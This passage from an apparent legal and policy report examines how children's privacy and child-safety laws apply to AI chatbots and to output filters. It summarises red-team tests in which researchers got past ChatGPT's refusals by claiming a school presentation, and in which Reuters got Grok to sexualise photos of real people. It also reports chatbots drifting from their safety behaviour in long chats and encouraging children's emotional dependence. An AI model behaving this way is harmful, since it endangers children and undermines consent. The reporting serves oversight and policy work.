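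The homework company may need an additional permission, depending on what the host does with the girl's message after answering it. The chatbot can't work unless her message reaches the model, so a host that only runs the model is supporting the service, and the rule does not treat it as a third party. If the host also trains on her message, it is using her information for another purpose, which makes it a third party. The company then needs the additional permission, even though it sends the same message in both cases. It therefore has to read the host's terms closely and check them again when they change.

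The FTC's statement concerns disclosure to others, so it is narrower than some summaries suggest. A developer that runs its own children's chatbot and does its own training on the chats discloses nothing to a third party, but it still has to describe the training in its notice and obtain parental consent for that use. If it decides to train on the chats only after parents have consented to other uses, that would probably be a material change, which requires their consent again.

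The retention limit may cause developers more trouble than the consent rule, because even if a parent agrees to training, the company is not allowed to keep the child's messages in a dataset forever.

### The one place where COPPA accepts redaction

Under the rule, a company collects personal information when it enables a child to make that information public, for instance on a message board. This does not count as collection if the company takes reasonable measures to delete "all or virtually all" of the information from the child's posting before publication, and also deletes it from its own records.

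Before 2013, the operator had to remove every item. The FTC relaxed the standard partly so that companies could use automated systems. In this one situation, US privacy law accepts an imperfect filter in place of a parent's consent. The rule gives no figure for "virtually all". Hsu and Berlin's detector might come close for payment card numbers, but Presidio, which missed most items in the test by Vats and colleagues, would not.

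The homework service could use the exception if it had a public gallery for stories that children write. A filter would remove the girl's name and school before her story appeared, and the company would delete the original. The company would then not need a parent's consent to publish the story.

The company would still need parental consent for the chat in which the child wrote the story. The exception covers only information collected by letting a child publish it, and a company collects a private message by receiving it. The exception also requires the filter to work on the child's words, but an output filter works on the model's. A chatbot service usually has to keep the child's words at least until the conversation ends.

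There is a reasonable case for extending the exception to chatbots. A chatbot that masked names on arrival and stored nothing else would probably expose children to less risk than a filtered message board, which publishes what they write. The FTC already waives consent for voice recordings if the company deletes them quickly and does nothing else with them. But consent also gives parents a say in whether their child uses the service at all, which a filter can't do.

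### Fines and orders to delete models

Under COPPA, the FTC can seek civil penalties, and settlements often also require the company to take action on the data. Most of these cases don't involve chatbots, but they show what the agency considers a violation and what remedies it demands.

| Company | Year | Penalty | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musical.ly (later TikTok) | 2019 | $5.7 million | Destroy improperly collected data or obtain consent for it |
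| WW and Kurbo | 2022 | $1.5 million | Delete the data and the models built with it |
| Edmodo | 2023 | $6 million, suspended because it could not pay | Delete models built with data collected without valid consent |
| Amazon (Alexa) | 2023 | $25 million | Delete inactive child profiles; stop using data that parents asked it to delete |
| Disney | 2025 | $10 million | Review how it labels videos made for children |

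Kurbo was a weight-loss app for children as young as eight, run by the company once called Weight Watchers. The FTC alleged that children could sign up by saying they were at least 13, and that hundreds later changed their birth dates to show they were younger but were allowed to keep using the app. The settlement required the companies to destroy any models or algorithms they had built with the children's data. Without such an order, a company could delete the records, pay a fairly small fine and keep the models or algorithms, which are the most valuable product of the data.

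An output filter would not satisfy an order like this, because the order is triggered by the data used to train the model, whether or not the model ever reveals a child's name.

The remedy in the Amazon case was milder. The FTC alleged that Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, kept children's voice recordings indefinitely by default, and that Amazon sometimes kept written transcripts after parents had asked it to delete the recordings. Amazon kept recordings partly to improve its speech recognition. Three FTC commissioners wrote that machine learning is no excuse for breaking the law. The settlement barred Amazon from using data covered by deletion requests to create or improve products, but it did not require Amazon to destroy Alexa's existing models.

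It is hard to predict which remedy the FTC would seek against a large language model. Destroying a model trained on much of the public web would cost far more than destroying a diet app's algorithm, and a judge might be reluctant to order it if only a small share of the model's later training came from children's chats. A developer can limit its exposure by keeping an earlier version of the model that was never trained on the chats.

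In the largest recent case, the Justice Department sued TikTok and its parent company, ByteDance, in 2024 on a referral from the FTC. According to MediaPost's *TikTok, DOJ Settle Children's Privacy Charges For $400M* (2026), the department alleged that TikTok let children under 13 bypass a "Kids Mode" that would have restricted data collection. The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures $400M Settlement with TikTok and ByteDance* (2026) announced the settlement in August 2026. TikTok agreed to pay $300 million at once and will owe another $100 million if a court lifts the 2019 order against Musical.ly. There was no finding of liability.

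That 2019 order, which is still in force, also made the company take down every video by a user under 13 (Constantin, 2026, *A judge won't lift the order TikTok priced at $100m*). The department argued that TikTok had changed its ownership, management and privacy practices since 2024, but Judge George Wu was not persuaded. At a hearing on 21 September 2026, he said he would not end the order just because the department asked, according to Law360's *'So What?': Judge Pans DOJ Bid To End TikTok Consent Decree*. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026), however, reported that he had rejected the whole settlement. On either account, the extra $100 million is in doubt.

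### Investigations and lawsuits over chatbots

The FTC does not appear to have brought a COPPA case against the maker of a general AI chatbot. In September 2025 it opened a study of companion chatbots and ordered seven companies to provide information: Alphabet, Character.AI's maker, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI (techyes, *Ftc ai chatbot companion kids teens study*). The FTC asked how they make money from these chatbots and how they try to limit harm to users. It used a power that allows broad studies of an industry (Alston & Bird, 2025). Such a study can lead to enforcement but is not an accusation. The agency does not seem to have published any findings.

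A year later, the FTC confirmed a separate investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) summarises press reports that the investigation concerns unfair or deceptive practices and possible harm to consumers. The reports do not mention specific conduct, so it is too early to call this a children's privacy case.

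In September 2025 the FTC alleged that Apitor, which makes a robot toy, had collected children's location data and shared it with a Chinese third party without parental notice or consent, according to Reed Smith's *It's all about the kids*. A homework company that builds another firm's chatbot into its app may similarly be held responsible for data that the other firm collects from its users.

States and parents have been quicker to sue chatbot makers. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI's maker and its founders in January 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky v. Character.AI* (2026) reports five counts and a demand for $2,000 per willful violation. One allegation is that the company collected children's data without parental consent, and others concern harmful answers. The state also alleges that some characters were modeled on *Paw Patrol*, *Bluey* and *Sesame Street*. If Kentucky can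 prove this, it would help show under COPPA that at least part of the service was directed to children.

Character.AI later filed for bankruptcy, and its stored chats became an asset that could be sold. An output filter would not have reduced this store of chats. In October 2026, 40 attorneys general asked for protections in any sale (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). They pointed to private conversations with children and adults about mental health and relationships, and warned that a buyer could reverse the company's voluntary limits on minors. Character.AI has since said that the winning bidder, whose purchase still needs court approval, will not receive the accounts and data of users under 18.

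The lawsuit that bears most directly on consent is a proposed class action against OpenAI, which a mother in Hawaii filed on 13 October 2026 for her 12-year-old daughter and 16-year-old son. According to the complaint, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Sued in Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (2026), children sign up by giving their names, saying they are at least 13 and clicking "Continue". The complaint alleges that OpenAI builds profiles of children and trains its models on their data. *OpenAI sued over children safety and data use* (Arntz, 2026) reports that the complaint also describes a child under 13 who told ChatGPT her age and went on using it. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "misguided" and points to its protections for younger users. No court has ruled on the claims.

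If the allegation about the girl's age is true, it raises the question of whether a company knows what a message says when only its software has read it. This court may never answer that question, because COPPA doesn't let parents sue. The family instead argues that ChatGPT's terms of use are void for minors under California law and that OpenAI has unjustly enriched itself, and it wants a share of the company. The 16-year-old is also too old for COPPA. A bill in Congress nicknamed COPPA 2.0 would extend protection to teenagers.

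### Children under the GDPR and in Britain

The GDPR's parental consent rule, Article 8, is narrower than COPPA's because it applies only if the company relies on consent as its legal basis. Children can consent alone at 16 in Germany and Ireland, 15 in France and 14 in Italy. For younger children, the company must make reasonable efforts to verify that a parent has agreed. A homework company could try to avoid Article 8 by relying on legitimate interests, but it would face a balancing test that gives particular weight to children's interests. It would probably need explicit consent anyway to process data about the girl's asthma.

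Article 25 applies whatever the legal basis. By default, a company may process only the data that each purpose requires. This limits how much data it collects, how far it processes the data, how long it stores the data and who can access it. An output filter can help limit access but does very little to limit collection, processing or storage.

In February 2023 Italy's Garante applied the GDPR to a companion chatbot, ordering Replika's American maker, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data. Replika asked new users for a name, email address and gender but had no way to check their ages, and it did not block users who said they were minors. In 2025 the Garante fined Luka €5 million after finding that it had not identified a legal basis for its processing, that its privacy notice was inadequate, and that it had no age checks even though it claimed to exclude minors. Luka had since added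 age checks, but the Garante found them deficient. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) treats age verification as the most immediate compliance test for companion apps.

A filter on sexual replies would have addressed some of the Garante's initial concerns. It would not have supplied a legal basis, explained the processing to users or kept a ten-year-old from confiding in the app. The fine is less open to the objection that undid the Garante's decision against OpenAI, because Luka had no main establishment in another EU country whose authority could take over the case.

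Britain has gone further by regulating how services are designed. The ICO's Children's Code, which companies have had to follow since September 2021, sets 15 standards for online services that people under 18 are likely to use, including many that are not aimed at children. Companies must put the child's best interests first, collect as little data as possible, switch on the most private settings by default and avoid nudging children into giving away more data. The ICO and the courts must take the code into account, although it is not a separate law.

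In 2023 the ICO fined TikTok £12.7 million, mainly for processing the data of children under 13 without parental consent. The same year, it issued a preliminary notice to Snap over My AI, a chatbot in Snapchat, because Snap seemed not to have properly assessed the chatbot's privacy risks to users aged 13 to 17 before launching it. Snap carried out a fuller assessment, and the ICO closed the case in May 2024. A company can list a filter as a safeguard in such an assessment, but only after it has worked out what data children will give the chatbot and where that data will go.

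### Checking ages collects more data

A service that wants to treat children differently has to find out which users are children, and most ways of doing this require more personal data. Asking for a birth date collects little, but users can easily lie. An ID document is more reliable, but it reveals a name, a face and often an address. Software that estimates age from a selfie can usually distinguish a child from a 40-year-old, but it can't reliably tell a 12-year-old from a 13-year-old. A service can also guess age from behavior, as OpenAI began doing in ChatGPT in 2026 to find users under 18. Adults misjudged as minors can prove their age with a selfie.

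An age check applies to every user, not just children. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, 20,000 of them under 13, and an age estimate with invented error rates catches 90% of these children and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. The service would flag 18,000 children and 49,000 older users. If it asked everyone it flagged for ID, nearly three quarters of the documents would come from older users it had no need to check.

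The documents are also attractive to thieves. In October 2025 Discord, a chat service, said that hackers had breached one of its contractors and might have obtained the ID photos of about 70,000 users. The contractor used the photos to review disputes about users' ages.

A company that scans a child's face to find out whether she is under 13 may already have collected her personal information without the parental consent that COPPA requires. In February 2026, the FTC announced that it would not enforce COPPA against data collection for age checks if companies use the data only to determine age and delete it promptly afterward, among other conditions (Feiner, 2026, *FTC declines to enforce a kids privacy law*). This is a promise by the current commission and does not change the rule.

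The FTC is also encouraging companies to adopt age verification. It held a workshop on the technology in January 2026, and its settlement with Disney includes an incentive that Cybersecurity Law Report's *Enforcement Lessons From Disney and Four Other FTC Children's Privacy Actions* describes as novel. Disney must run a program to review how it labels its YouTube videos, but it can phase the program out if YouTube introduces age checks good enough to ensure compliance with COPPA and Disney uses them.

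European regulators focus more on limiting what the check reveals. The EDPB said in February 2025 that companies should choose the least intrusive effective method and should not use age checks to identify, locate, profile or track people. The CNIL has promoted a design in which an independent body confirms a user's age without learning which website she wants to visit, and the website learns only whether she is old enough. This works well for adults, who have documents to show that body, but many ten-year-olds have none, so a service for young children usually has to go through a parent.

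Under the Children's Code, a company that can't establish its users' ages with enough certainty for the risks involved can apply the code's protections to all of them. The company behind a homework chatbot could do this by collecting little data from anyone, deleting chats quickly and never training on them. It would then have less reason to check ages in Britain, but in the United States it would still need a parent's consent before collecting the name of a child under 13.

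## Laws against content that harms children

Suppose the father has given his consent, and his daughter asks the homework chatbot how to lose weight. If it tells her to skip meals, the answer itself is harmful, and a filter can prevent the harm by blocking it. The case for output filters is stronger here than under data protection law, because the law regulates the same text that the filter checks. But the newer child safety laws also limit how long a child may chat, and they specify what the company must investigate before launch and what it must do in an emergency.

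### California's chatbot laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, has applied since January 2026. It covers companion chatbots, meaning AI systems that give human-like answers, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. A chatbot can qualify even if its operator doesn't sell it as a companion. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect the definition to include some general-purpose chatbots. A homework chatbot that remembers the girl and asks about her day might also qualify.

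SB 243 prohibits operating such a chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Known minors must get break reminders at least every three hours, and operators must take reasonable measures to avoid showing them sexually explicit images. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

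On 10 September 2026, California enacted a much longer law, SB 1119. It is called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The bill passed 39 to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly, according to *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office. Even OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, backed it (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

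The enacted text, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, replaces SB 243's duties toward known minors. The old duties appear to end in January 2027 and most of the new ones to begin that July, so California may have neither set of rules for minors for six months. The general suicide protocol stays in force throughout.

From July 2027, an operator that admits children must take reasonable measures to stop its chatbot from doing any of fourteen things. They include:

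- encouraging a child to self-harm, drink alcohol or eat in a disordered way;
- engaging in obscene or sexually abusive material with a child;
- trying to diagnose or treat a child's health problems, unless the chatbot is a regulated medical device;
- expressing romantic interest in a child;
- claiming to be human or conscious;
- praising a child excessively, or encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support;
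- discouraging a child from taking breaks.

A filter can check for all of these, because each is something the chatbot writes. Some, such as a claim to be human, are easy to recognise, but others depend on the conversation. "You're the cleverest person I know" is excessive praise for one correct sum, but a filter that checks each answer separately has no record of what the praise was for. If the girl asks whether she can run up stairs with asthma, a detailed answer might count as treating her, but a refusal might leave her without a useful warning.

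Adam's Law requires "reasonable measures," so an operator can comply even if its filter misses a dangerous answer. AB 1064, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2025, would instead have barred companion chatbots for children if they were foreseeably capable of certain harms. A chatbot whose filter catches 99% of dangerous answers is still foreseeably capable of giving the other 1%. According to Newsday, Newsom said the bill's broad restrictions might unintentionally lead to a total ban for minors.

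The rest of Adam's Law concerns parts of the service other than the chatbot's answers. Unless a parent changes the settings, a child gets no push notifications and can use the chatbot for at most an hour at a time and two hours a day. The operator must establish each user's age or give everyone the child protections. Before releasing a new chatbot, it must assess the risks to children and document what it did about them. An independent auditor must check the operator's compliance by 2029 and every two years after that.

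### Britain, the EU and the US Congress

Britain's Online Safety Act predates most chatbots and covers only some of them. It applies to a chatbot if users can share content with each other, if it searches the web, or if it produces pornography, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. A homework chatbot that talks with one child and doesn't search the web probably falls outside the Act, but it may fall within it if the company adds web search. In February 2026 the government announced that it would close this gap and make all chatbots subject to the duties on illegal content.

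A filter can meet at most some of the duties of services covered by the Act. These services must assess risks, reduce them, and give users a way to report content and complain. Those that provide pornography must also use highly effective age checks. GRC Report's *Ofcom Turns Up the Heat on AI & Platform Safety* describes a case that Ofcom, the regulator, has opened over age checks against the companion chatbot Novi. If a filter removed all sexual content from Novi, the service might no longer need age checks, which would be one of the few cases where filtering replaces another duty.

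The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms accessible to minors to take appropriate and proportionate measures to protect minors' privacy, safety and security. Very large platforms and search engines must also analyse systemic risks, including risks to children, and undergo yearly independent audits. The Commission has classed ChatGPT as a very large search engine.

In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed that a different EU law, the AI Act, would ban AI systems that create child sexual abuse material (CSAM) or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban would also cover general systems that a company puts on the market without reasonable safety measures against such images, and companies would have until 2 December 2026 to comply. Output filters are an obvious safety measure of this kind, so this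 may be the rule that comes closest to requiring them.

In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026, platforms that host users' content have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. An output filter can keep a chatbot from making such an image, but it can't remove one that is already online.

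No comprehensive federal law regulates children's chatbots. The U.S. Senate's *CHATBOT Act*, introduced in April 2026, would require a family account for users under 13 and verifiable parental consent for teenagers. It would apply to open-ended public chatbots but not to narrow ones such as customer service bots, according to eWeek's *CHATBOT Act Would Force AI Vendors to Build Parental Controls*. A separate Senate bill to restrict children's use of chatbots passed its committee by 22 votes to 0. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its new term begins in January 2027.

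### Which duties a filter can meet

| Duty | Main source | Output filter |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent sexual, self-harm and similar answers | SB 243, Adam's Law, agreed AI Act ban | Can be sufficient |
| Refer users in crisis to help | SB 243, Adam's Law | Helpful |
| Remove reported intimate images | Take It Down Act | Helpful only against new versions |
| Assess risks before launch | Adam's Law, Online Safety Act, Digital Services Act | Irrelevant, though the assessment should cover the filter |
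| Establish users' ages | Adam's Law, Online Safety Act | Irrelevant |
| Limit time, notifications and memory | Adam's Law | Irrelevant |
| Handle complaints, publish reports, undergo audits | Adam's Law, Online Safety Act, Digital Services Act | Irrelevant, apart from supplying some of the figures |

Crisis referral is difficult to handle with an output filter. If a child writes that she doesn't want to be here any more and the model answers kindly, the filter has nothing to block. The sign of danger is in her message, so the operator needs a classifier that reads what users write. An output filter can at most check that the reply includes a helpline.

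Adam's Law then requires a judgment that no filter can complete. If the operator determines that a threat of suicide or self-harm is credible and imminent, it must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. It must not notify the parent if doing so risks serious harm to the child. The girl's messages may suggest that she is afraid of someone at home, but a self-harm score doesn't measure that. After giving such a notice, the operator must also keep the relevant conversations for at least three years, which adds to the store of sensitive chats.

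### How well classifiers recognise danger

Classifiers for harmful content work like the trained classifiers that detect personal data, but their categories are vaguer than, for example, a card number. People can disagree about whether a poem about death encourages suicide. OpenAI's open moderation model gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, scored about 0.83 on F1, the combined measure of precision and recall, on a public test set that includes sexual content and self-harm. Newer models probably do better, but some of the remaining errors come from examples that people would label differently.

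False alarms are a serious problem, as they are for personal data, because the cases a filter must detect are rare. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, a service with a million child users would have 1,500 such children a week. A hypothetical classifier that detects 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other children would find 1,425, miss 75, and flag nearly 10,000 by mistake, so only about one alarm in eight would be correct.

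That ratio is tolerable if the chatbot only adds a helpline number to its answer, but much worse if each alarm sends a message to a parent. At OpenAI, trained staff review possible emergencies before the company contacts parents. This reduces false alarms but means that people read children's private conversations.

A good classifier also can't protect children if its flags don't trigger a response. Raine's parents allege in their lawsuit that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that the conversations continued. They also allege that the system gave a photograph from his last day a self-harm score of 0%. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death and says ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. If the parents' figures are right, some of the failure was in detection, but more of it was in how OpenAI had planned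 to respond to flagged messages.

### Long conversations

On the day the Raines sued, in August 2025, OpenAI published a statement about people in distress. It said that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, it said, ChatGPT might correctly give a hotline number when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that violates OpenAI's rules. The company added that its classifiers sometimes failed to block content because they rated it as less severe than it was.

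A model and a separate output filter can fail in different ways. The model takes the whole conversation into account and can gradually adopt its tone. A filter that reads each answer on its own doesn't drift like this, which is an argument for having one, but it misses harm that builds up over many messages. For example, "You can always talk to me instead" is harmless in most conversations but dangerous when a child has just said she wants to tell her mother something. A filter that reads the whole conversation can catch this, but it costs more to run and the conversation may influence it too.

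Later tests gave mixed results. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the previous version, and remained more than 95% reliable in long conversations. A month later, Common Sense Media, an American children's advocacy group, and a Stanford laboratory tested four leading chatbots as teenagers with mental health problems might use them. The chatbots often handled explicit single messages well but missed warning signs scattered over a longer exchange. The tests differ in who ran them and in how openly the simulated user expressed distress, so both results could be accurate.

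Under California's Adam's Law, even users aged 16 or 17 can't have persistent memory by default unless the operator has effective controls to keep its safety measures from degrading. One control mentioned in the law is a limit on the number of turns. Such a limit is a minor inconvenience for homework, since a student can start a new chat for each assignment.

### Researchers posing as children

Testing a chatbot through a child's account shows what age settings, model training and filters achieve together. In August 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported that its researchers had posed as 13-year-olds on ChatGPT. The chatbot often refused at first, then complied when the researchers said the information was for a presentation or a friend. The group also sent 60 harmful prompts repeatedly through OpenAI's developer interface and judged 53% of the 1,200 answers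 harmful. That figure is weak evidence about the app, because the developer interface lacks some of the app's protections.

In September 2025, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative reported on 50 hours of conversation with Character.AI characters through accounts registered to children. They counted 669 harmful interactions, or roughly one every four and a half minutes. Many involved sexual or romantic approaches to the supposed child. The researchers chose the characters and steered some of the conversations, so an ordinary child would probably have encountered fewer. Still, they used the service as its designers intended, and whatever filter was running did not block the answers.

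OpenAI has since introduced parental controls and age prediction. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to users under 18 in November 2025, rather than relying on a stricter filter alone.

### Grok's sexual images

In late 2025, users of the social network X discovered that its chatbot, xAI's Grok, would undress people in photographs. Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* describes realistic sexualised images of women and children made without their consent. Users only had to reply to someone's photo with a request, and Grok would post the edited image publicly below it.

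The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days around the new year, some 23,000 of which appeared to show children. It extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 images. The estimate for children is rough because it rests on only about a hundred images in that sample, but even half of 23,000 would be a very large number.

According to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*, X first limited image generation through the Grok account to paying subscribers. Fewer people could then make such images, but the images were just as illegal. In mid-January, X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in bikinis or similar clothing for any user, and that X would block such images elsewhere in its service in countries where they are illegal.

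Nine Reuters reporters then tested the restrictions by uploading clothed photographs of themselves or colleagues and asking Grok for sexualised versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in the first round, in mid-January, and 29 of 43 in the second, at the end of the month. Grok's public account had largely stopped posting such pictures by then, but the chatbot still made them in private. Competing chatbots refused the same requests. Everyone photographed was an adult, so the test doesn't show how Grok would have handled pictures of children.

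The case suggests that a filter has to cover every route to the model, because restrictions on a public account don't affect an app that uses the same model. It also suggests that the filter's rule has to be one that software can check. Software can't determine from a photograph whether someone consented, so a rule that depends on consent will fail often. A rule against sexualising any uploaded photo of a real person wouldn't require that judgment. It would also block a few lawful requests, such as those from an adult using a picture of herself, but that seems a minor drawback.

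### How authorities responded to Grok

Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January 2026. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* lists possible intimate image abuse, CSAM, and pornography that children could see, and mentions fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue. Ofcom also asked whether X had updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to its service, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026). The restrictions X added in January don't affect the answer, because the question is about what X did before it released the feature.

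The Act's gap for standalone chatbots soon limited the case. In February, Ofcom said that the Act restricted its power over illegal images made by standalone chatbots and that it could not investigate xAI, which had built the image generator (MLex, *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI*, 2026). It could still pursue X for how the images spread on the network.

Ofcom also ran its own tests in February and March, a "behavioural audit" in which its researchers used accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the investigation to X's duties on illegal content and on complaints and reporting. It had not announced a decision by then, although CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* had reported that Ofcom expected a provisional decision to take a few months.

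The European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act on 26 January to examine whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks before it deployed Grok's features in the EU. Ireland's Data Protection Commission followed in February with an inquiry under the GDPR, separate from its earlier one about training data. The inquiry covers whether X had a legal basis for processing people's photographs in this way, built data protection into the design, and carried out the required impact assessment. Britain's ICO also opened investigations into X and xAI. A sexualised image of a real child is personal data about that child, so the same picture can breach both content law and data protection law.

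California's attorney general announced an investigation of xAI in January, according to CyberMaterial's *State AGs Investigate OpenAI*, and within days ordered the company to stop creating and distributing such images. Of all these responses, California's order came closest to requiring a working filter, while the European authorities mostly asked what the companies had done before launch.

### Abuse images and the limits of filtering

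For most harmful content, a company complies if the child never sees it. But the law punishes people who make or possess child sexual abuse material (CSAM) even if they show it to nobody. British law treats downloading an abuse image as making one, and covers realistic computer-generated images as well as photographs. US federal law covers images of real children, altered pictures of identifiable children, and computer-generated images that viewers can't distinguish from real ones.

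American law is less settled for images of children who don't exist. The Supreme Court struck down a broad ban on virtual child pornography in 2002, and prosecutors now often rely on a law against obscene depictions of minors. In 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin held that the government could not prosecute a man for possessing such AI-generated images at home, though it could prosecute him for producing and distributing them. The government appealed.

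If Grok's model generates an illegal image and an output filter deletes it, the image still exists briefly on a server, even though the user never sees it. The company would probably not be guilty of a crime in the United States, where the offences require knowledge. An input filter that rejects the request is safer because the model never begins generating the image.

Detecting CSAM also creates legal duties. A US provider that learns of apparent CSAM on its service must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children and preserve the material for a year. A filter that blocked such images without reporting them would not satisfy this duty. The law doesn't require providers to search for CSAM, so a company that installs a filter may acquire reporting duties that a competitor without one avoids.

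### Abuse images in training data

In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported on LAION-5B, a dataset of more than five billion links to captioned web images. Developers had used parts of it to train image generators, including an early version of Stable Diffusion. To find abuse images without looking at them, Thiel selected suspicious entries with a classifier and compared them with known abuse images using perceptual hashes. These are short codes that stay nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses a picture. Canada's child protection centre helped verify the results.

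Thiel found 3,226 suspected items, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008. The true number was probably higher, because many links no longer worked and hash matching detects only images that someone has already catalogued. LAION withdrew the dataset and published a cleaned version in August 2024 with 2,236 links removed.

LAION had distributed links, but a developer who downloaded the images to train a model may have held illegal ones on its own servers, and an output filter does not change that. Each copy further harms the child it shows, and the model may have learned from it to generate new illegal images. A filter is useful here if it runs before training, comparing each image's hash with lists of known hashes and discarding the matches. Amazon did this and reported hundreds of thousands of suspected items from its AI training data in 2025. It set a low threshold for flagging items,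 so many of those may have been false alarms.

Even a model trained on a cleaned dataset may be able to combine what it learned about children's appearance from family photos with what it learned about sex from adult pornography. Thorn, an American child protection organisation, therefore asks developers to keep pictures of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content. An output filter is still worth having as a second barrier for models whose developers did not separate the two.

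### Testing a model without breaking the law

To prove that a filter stops abuse images, a company would normally try to make the model produce them, but a test that does produce them may be a crime. US federal law has no general exception for safety testing. It offers a defence to someone who possesses fewer than three abuse images and promptly destroys or reports them, but this doesn't help a tester who plans to send thousands of prompts.

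Developers work around this by testing the components separately. They can check whether a model generates adult sexual images and whether it draws realistic children, then infer that a model that does both could combine them. They can test whether an input filter rejects illegal requests with the image generator switched off. They can also test a hash matcher by adding harmless pictures to its list. With these indirect methods, a company can show that its filter rejects certain words, but not that the image generator would have failed to produce the image.

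In November 2025, the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise developers and child protection organisations to test whether models can produce child abuse images. Safety testers elsewhere have good reason to want similar authorisation, because without it, outsiders are least able to test the filter that matters most, the one that blocks these images.

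### The state lawsuits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. Each sued in its own state courts, hoping to try the case before a local jury. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, the suits all allege deceptive marketing, claiming that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe while it rushed its safety tests and let harm to minors spread.

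Arizona's five claims are a good guide to the others. The table sets out what a better filter would have changed.

| Arizona's claim | Effect of a better output filter |
|---|---|
| OpenAI made false statements about safety, suitability for teenagers and human oversight | Could have made some of the statements true |
| It hid manipulative features, such as human-like behaviour and flattery, that make users dependent | Little |
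| It sold an addictive and dangerous product without adequate age checks or testing | Fewer dangerous answers, but no age checks or tests |
| It offered unlicensed and often wrong medical, legal and accounting advice | Could have blocked much of it |
| It hid hacking incidents that followed from badly isolated tests | None |

The states therefore challenge both the missing filters and the design, but mainly the design. Arkansas and Montana add privacy claims about the collection of minors' data. Montana's law forbids design features that significantly increase a minor's use of a service without consent, whatever the chatbot writes. The states want civil penalties, deletion of data, and injunctions that could halt some advanced AI testing until OpenAI adopts certain safeguards. A court could order a filter as one of those safeguards.

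Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June. According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the complaint alleges both that ChatGPT gives harmful answers, such as suicide instructions for children, and that minors become addicted to a tool that feigns compassion. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* quotes OpenAI's advertisements to parents about "always-on teen safety protections". When a company advertises its filter, each serious miss becomes possible evidence of deception, a risk that competitors avoid if they make no such claims.

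Less than two weeks later, 42 states served a joint subpoena on OpenAI (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). OpenAI replied that ChatGPT directs people in difficulty to real-world help and that the company had built age prediction and tools for parents (Associated Press, 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*). Most of these measures are not output filters, so OpenAI seems to accept that filtering answers isn't enough. No court has decided whether the measures are adequate.

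### Character.AI in court

The most important ruling so far on whether a chatbot's design can make its maker liable came in a private lawsuit. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's maker, its founders and Google in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had become deeply attached to a character on the service, died by suicide. The defendants argued that the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes.

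In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She allowed product liability claims over defects in the app, but not over the ideas it expressed. The alleged defects included the lack of age checks and of a way for users to exclude indecent content. On this approach, a missing filter is itself a design defect, so filters cannot be fully separated from design.

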